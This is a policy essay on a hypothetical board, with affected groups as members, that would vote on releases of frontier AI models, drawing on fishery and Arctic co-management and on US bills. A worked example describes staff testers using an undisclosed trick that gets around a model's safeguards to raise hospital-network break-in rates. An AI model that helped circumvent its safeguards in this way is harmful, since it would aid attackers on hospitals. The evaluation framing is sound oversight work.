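No country has a board through which affected people share decisions about releasing AI models, so the one described here is an illustration. California's SB 1047 would have created a state Board of Frontier Models to oversee the development of such models, but the governor vetoed the bill (California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, 2025).

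The hypothetical board has nine voting members. Hospital associations, unions, consumer groups and similar organisations choose four of them. Two are members of the public picked at random, the government appoints two, and these eight choose the ninth, who chairs the board. Developers can attend and speak but can't vote. A release needs five votes.

A separate panel of scientists would judge whether a model exceeds a fixed limit on risk. Neither the board nor the developers would choose the panel. This would avoid a weakness in the US fishery system, where councils can appoint their own scientific committees.

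### Nine features and the evidence for them

| Feature | Case behind it | Strength of the evidence | What AI changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defined trigger | Nunavut Water Board, whose powers depend on a project's size | Weak, since nobody has compared different triggers | The trigger must cover internal use and major upgrades |
| Guaranteed access to test results | Alaskan citizens' council | Moderate: access exposed faults but didn't get them fixed | The board also needs access to the model |
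| Own technical staff | Bowhead whale census | Moderate, mainly from one clear success | Staff need a lot of computing power |
| Risk ceiling, kept apart from bargaining over benefits | US catch limits | Fairly strong, though other reforms came at the same time | Nobody has an agreed unit of risk |
| Written reasons and deadlines | *Makivik v. Canada* and the northern boards | Moderate, from one judgment and White's interviews | Each step must take days instead of months |
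| Independent funding | Alaskan citizens' council | Moderate for doing the work, weak for survival | All developers should pay a levy, so that no single company can withhold the money |
| Right to publish, with narrow redaction | Alaskan citizens' council | Moderate: its warnings led to a federal review | Someone other than the developer must rule on redactions |
| Access to courts | Red snapper permits and the Mackenzie Valley merger | Fairly strong, but from few cases | A court must be able to act before the release |
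| Entrenchment with review | Mackenzie Valley merger | Fairly strong for entrenchment, weak for review clauses | Reviews should come about every two years |

No co-management body has had all nine features, so there is no evidence of how the nine would work together. A board with its own staff, a right to publish and a right to sue might also quarrel with developers more than any body in the table did with its partners.

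The trigger and the risk ceiling need the most adaptation. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, shows how a trigger can leave out developers it should cover. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the July version, which the bill's sponsor has since revised. That version covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including those used in any later substantial modification. But it required continuous outside checks only for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, measured over three years. A company that spent $50 billion on a model for its own use and sold almost nothing would have been exempt from those checks.

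The invented board therefore ignores revenue. The developer of a large model has to file when anyone outside the training team first uses it, when customers first get access, and before publishing the weights. The board's staff can clear a minor upgrade in three days.

Scientists have methods for estimating what weight of fish can safely be caught, but Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, notes that there is no established science for measuring the risks of an AI system or reliably reducing them. She does give an example of a limit that a government could set: a model should not make it more likely that a terrorist group or similar body could develop a biological weapon than existing non-AI tools do.

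The July version of the FRONTIER Act instead treated a model's risks as acceptable if safeguards ensured that the expected benefits outweighed the catastrophic risk. A more useful model could therefore be more dangerous and still pass. The fishery councils made a similar trade between risk and benefits before 2006. To prevent this trade, a ceiling on risk has to be set without counting the benefits.

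Calling the ceiling "scientific" can also be misleading. Scientists can estimate how much a model helps an attacker, but they have no special authority to say how much help is tolerable. In the invented system, the legislature sets the tolerable level in advance, after hearing from the board, and the scientific panel applies it. The board can't approve a model that the panel finds above the ceiling, and it can't refuse one that is clearly below, though it can attach conditions. It can choose freely only when the panel can't tell whether a model is above the ceiling, which may happen often with today's tests.

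### A disputed release

Suppose a developer wants to offer a new model to the public from its own servers. The ceiling for hospital cyberattacks is a rise of five percentage points in the share of unskilled people who manage to break into a copy of a hospital network with the model's help. All the numbers in this example are invented.

The developer gave 200 volunteers two hours each. Two of the 100 who used ordinary tools got in, compared with four of the 100 who used the model, a rise of two percentage points. The board's staff think two hours is too short, and they know of a trick that gets around the model's safeguards, so they repeat the test with eight hours each and the trick. This time three people get in with ordinary tools and 11 with the model, a rise of eight percentage points.

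The developer replies that it can block the trick and that a real hospital would notice an eight-hour attack. The scientific panel points out the more basic problem that, with only 100 people in each group, luck has a large effect on the result. The 95 percent range is about –3 to 7 points for the developer's test and 1 to 15 for the staff's. The ceiling of five points lies inside both ranges, so neither test shows whether the model is above or below it.

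The board therefore has to decide. On day 30 it votes six to three to block release until the developer has blocked the trick and someone has repeated the longer test with 600 people in each group. If nothing has changed, a test of that size should give a range of about 5.2 to 10.8 points, clearly above the ceiling. If the fix works and only 30 of the 600 people with the model get in, compared with 18 of the 600 without it, the range is about –0.2 to 4.2, and the model passes. So a developer with a safe model has reason to want a larger test.

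The fix and the test take 60 days, and the board needs another 10 to confirm the result. But the developer disagrees with the board and wants to release the model immediately. The outcome depends on the board's level of power.

If the board can only advise, the developer has to publish its reasons within five days, as in the standard model for Alaskan oil councils. The developer can then release the AI model on day 35.

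If the board's decision stands unless a minister overrides it, a developer that objects can appeal to the minister. The minister has 15 days to accept the decision or return it with reasons, but can't rewrite it. The board then has 15 days to reconsider, and the minister has up to 15 more to make a final choice, so the process ends by day 75. If the minister misses a deadline, the board's decision stands.

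Under joint consent, the developer cannot appeal to a minister, but it can meet the condition, persuade two more members to vote for release, or ask a court to rule that the board has exceeded its powers.

| Rule | Who prevails | Earliest release | Delay after the board's vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | The developer | Day 35 | 5 days |
| Override with reasons, minister backs the developer | The minister | Day 75 | 45 days |
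| Override with reasons, minister backs the board | The board | Day 100, if the model passes | 70 days |
| Joint consent | The board | Day 100, if the model passes | 70 days |

A sensible developer would start on the fix at once under either of the stronger rules. It would then have little to lose by appealing to the minister and might release the model 25 days sooner, so it would probably appeal every time. Ministers would soon be deciding most disputed releases, and lobbyists would turn to them. Joint consent avoids this, but it gives the board more opportunity to abuse its position, for example by refusing a model until the developer funds a project the board favours. This is another reason to limit the board's grounds for refusal and to let a court check them.

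The right rule also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If the model is safe, joint consent delays its release by 65 days more than advice alone would. If the staff are right, about eight more in every 100 unskilled attackers would succeed under advice alone until the developer withdraws or repairs the model. The case for joint consent is much stronger if the developer plans to publish the weights, because it could not then withdraw or repair the model.

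### Who may see dangerous evidence?

The staff's trick for getting around the safeguards would help criminals, so the board can't discuss it in public. Developers are wary of sharing such information even with officials. *New AI Executive Order*, a guide from the law firm Jenner & Block, advises developers to get assurances of legal and technical protection before giving the government access to a model. *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, in the Washington Examiner, reports industry complaints about the auditing and data-sharing rules in an earlier bill.

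Courts and parliaments let some people outside the security services see secrets. In US federal trials, jurors can see classified evidence without a security clearance. In Canada, a committee of members of Parliament and senators with top-secret clearances reviews intelligence work. Its members have a permanent duty of secrecy, and the prime minister can have sensitive material removed from their reports. In some British national security cases, security-cleared lawyers called special advocates examine evidence that the person they represent may not see. Once they have seen it, they generally can't discuss the case with that person without permission.

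These precedents show that ordinary citizens and elected politicians can lawfully access secret evidence. They don't show that a board would keep secrets well, because a jury disbands after one case, while the board would handle dangerous material for years.

The hypothetical board reduces the risk of leaks by giving its members different levels of access. All nine see the test results, including the 11 successful break-ins. Only three, at least two of whom represent affected groups, see how the trick works. The three then tell the other six in writing whether the hidden details would change anyone's view of the results. The public learns which tests the staff ran, what the ceiling was, and how and why each member voted.

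The grounds for redaction have to be narrow. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have let developers remove information from their public reports to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security or their methods for preventing risks. "Trade secrets" could cover nearly anything a company finds embarrassing. In the invented system, a developer has to show an independent officer how publication would help an attacker or speed up a rival's research, and the officer rules within three days.

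Someone may still leak the file. Suppose the trick appears online on day 20, and the record of who read the file points to one member. That member is suspended pending an inquiry, and the organisation that chose them sends a replacement. The developer starts work on blocking the trick, which it needed to do anyway. The board keeps its power over the release, because if a leak removed that power, a developer that expected to lose the vote could gain from leaking the file itself.

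A leak of the model's weights would be much worse, since a vote on their release would then be pointless. The July version of the FRONTIER Act required developers to report unauthorised access to weights as an incident. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, says this version set the reporting deadline at 72 hours, down from 15 days in an earlier bill. Prompt reporting can help people prepare for attacks, but the board should also check a developer's security at the first filing, before many employees have access to the model.

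### Emergencies, capture and rivals

Thirty days may be too long in an emergency. For example, criminals might already be exploiting a flaw in hospital software that the new model can find and repair faster than anything else. In that case, the chair, the head of the technical staff and one member from an affected group could let named security teams use the model within 72 hours. Their permission would expire after 45 days and wouldn't cover the model's weights, and the full board would continue its ordinary review. Without these limits, developers might describe ordinary releases as urgent, much as state officials used research permits to open a wide red snapper season.

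In an emergency, someone may also need to stop a model quickly. The June export-control order against two Anthropic models covered only foreign nationals, but according to the Cato Institute, Anthropic found the order so complex that it cut off every customer to make sure it complied.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act had a more careful procedure. It would have let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model for 45 days on a preliminary finding of imminent catastrophic risk, or for 90 days on a full written finding. The bill required each order to state what it restricted and what would end it, and let the developer demand a quick hearing at which the government had to justify the order. A government department is better placed than a nine-member board to use such a power at short notice, so the invented board can request an emergency stop but can't order one.

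A developer may gain little by capturing one board member. Suppose it quietly promises a well-paid job to one of the six members who voted against release. If that member switches sides, the vote is still five to four against release, and the model has to wait. No member can raise the ceiling, and a two-year ban on working for a developer would make the offer less attractive. Capturing the technical staff would be more effective, since all nine members rely on them. Engineers may hope to work for a developer later, and few other employers can match its salaries. The board could send disputed tests to a second laboratory, but it has no complete remedy.

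Competition from abroad is harder to deal with. Suppose a foreign company releases a similar model on day 40, while the developer is still working on its fix. The developer will say that the delay no longer protects anyone. Whether that is true depends partly on how the ceiling treats existing models. If nine in 100 unskilled people can break in with the foreign model, and the panel counts that model as an ordinary tool, a domestic model with a success rate of 11 in 100 adds only two percentage points and passes. Each reckless release would then loosen the limit for everyone else. Hadfield's version avoids this by comparing a model with tools that don't use AI, but it could block a domestic model that is barely more dangerous than what criminals already have.

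It is probably better to keep the ceiling fixed and act against the foreign model too. Hadfield proposes a national register of frontier models, with penalties for businesses that buy an unregistered one. A foreign developer would have to register to reach those customers, and suspending its registration would work as an "off-switch". But criminals would ignore the register. If the foreign company had published its weights, the board could do little except require the domestic developer to help hospitals defend themselves.

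### A model that nobody outside can use

A developer that uses a model only internally has no customers to notice problems and no release date to miss. Hadfield's register would be much less effective here, because it relies on buyers to check a model's status.

Several US proposals cover companies' internal use of AI models. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked the Senate to require independent examination of models before companies deploy them, whether internally or externally. The SAFE AI Act would have government evaluators conduct these examinations, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have made large developers report catastrophic risks from internal use and let the government suspend that use.

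Internal use is the weakest part of the invented board's design. The board requires a filing before internal use begins, but it would struggle to detect a developer that didn't file. To do so, it would need evaluators inside the company, legal protection for employees who report a breach, and records of how the company uses its largest computers. Covering internal use would also give the board many more decisions to make, since researchers may try out several versions of a model in a week. A workable rule might let a small group of employees test a model freely and require a vote only before the model can act without a person approving each step, or before it takes over a large part of the company's research. These boundaries are vague, and developers would have good reasons to argue about them.

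### Contract, licence or statute

A contract is the fastest way to set up a board because it needs no new law. A developer could promise access, money and a right to publish, as the oil company did in Alaska. It could also promise to wait for the board's vote. The contract should let the board ask a court to stop a release, since compensation afterwards would be little use. But a contract binds only the company that signs it. A developer might offer access to avoid stricter rules, but it would be much less likely to give the board a veto while its competitors kept full control.

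A licence gives the government more leverage, because the company needs permission to go ahead. The government can make a shared board one of the conditions, as Canadian authorities did with the monitoring agency at the Ekati mine. In 2023, OpenAI publicly argued for licensing powerful models, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. But Just Security notes that the US administration could not lawfully have made licences mandatory through its June order without an existing statute to rely on or a new one from Congress.

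Registration is a lighter alternative. Under Hadfield's proposal, developers would tell the government how large a model is, what data they trained it on, what tests they ran and what risks they know about. They wouldn't have to meet any safety standard. The government would keep the information confidential, as it does with tax returns, so the law would have to give the board's members and staff access. A register would give a board much of the information it needs, but not the power to decide on releases.

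Only a statute could give affected people a say over every developer in a country, a levy to fund the board, and a right to go to court. The weakness of a statute is that developers help shape it. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make dangerous releases legally harder to prevent than they are now.

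A national law can also prevent local experiments. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from placing new duties on developers in areas such as outside audits and incident reporting, so a state probably could not have created a board like the hypothetical one. None of the three main bills now overrides stronger state laws, so a state could add a shared board to the federal system if one of them passed in its present form. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act call it "a floor – not a ceiling" and were still inviting comments on its text in November, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

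The routes can also be taken in sequence, with a contract first and legislation later. A contract could give a board access and staff within months, and the experience would help legislators decide which powers the board needed. If the contract had an end date, after which the developer had to accept binding powers or publicly refuse them, it would be harder to use a weak contract as an argument against passing any law.

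### Would an expert regulator do better?

A shared board could delay releases, as could any body that reviews models beforehand. US developers already accept some delay. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* explains that the voluntary federal review comes before a developer shares a model with trusted partners, so the public may wait longer than the 30 days allowed for the review. An earlier version of the order allowed 90 days. A board that worked alongside this review would add little delay to an undisputed release. In the invented dispute, it delayed release by up to 70 days, which is a real drawback if the model turns out to be safe.

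A nurse or a union official can't judge the technical questions about a frontier model, so the invented system gives those to scientists. The members decide whether to accept a risk that the scientists can't measure precisely. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) describes many decisions about AI as choices between values, which should belong to people who answer to the public. Lay members would still depend on their staff to explain the evidence honestly. If the staff presented only one side, the members might approve it as readily as the residents in Providence approved the city's playgrounds.

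But an elected government also answers to the public, so it could leave the decision to an ordinary expert regulator. The regulator could test models, demand documents and stop a release without waiting for a nine-member board to meet. It could build up knowledge across all the developers, and its employees would be easier to vet than members of the public. It would be the better choice for most of the work.

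Hadfield and Clark doubt that governments can keep up with the technology and propose "regulatory markets" instead. The government would decide the outcomes it wanted and license competing private regulators. Each developer would have to hire one, which would design detailed tests and check that the developer passed them. A private regulator that failed to deliver the outcomes could lose its licence. The independent verification organisations in the FRONTIER and MONITOR bills are also private bodies that check developers.

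A developer would prefer a lenient regulator, and the proposal relies on the government to notice leniency and punish it. Hadfield argues that private regulators would probably be no easier to capture than public ones, because a failed regulator would lose all its business. This argument may hold for common harms whose results appear quickly, such as biased hiring software, but it is much less convincing for rare disasters. Suppose a strict regulator allows a 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe each year and a lenient one allows 1 percent. Over ten years, the strict regulator has about a 99 percent chance of a clean record and the lenient one about 90 percent, so the government would usually see no difference between them. Clark works for Anthropic, which such a system would regulate, though this doesn't make the argument wrong.

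A shared board would have the same difficulty measuring rare risks, but it could add a party with the right to object when a regulator backs down. The hospitals in the example could see the evidence, demand reasons and go to court before the release. With an ordinary regulator, they might learn of the dispute only after an attack. A new government would also find the board harder to redirect, since others would choose most of its members.

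No study compares the two, so the case for adding a board is partly a matter of judgment. The Alaskan council's experience suggests building the regulator first, because a board that finds a fault needs someone with inspectors and penalties to get it fixed. The board could then have a limited role. A developer would need the board's consent to publish the weights of a model that the scientists couldn't clear. For models that stay on a developer's servers, the regulator could override the board if it gave its reasons and the board had time to answer them before the release.
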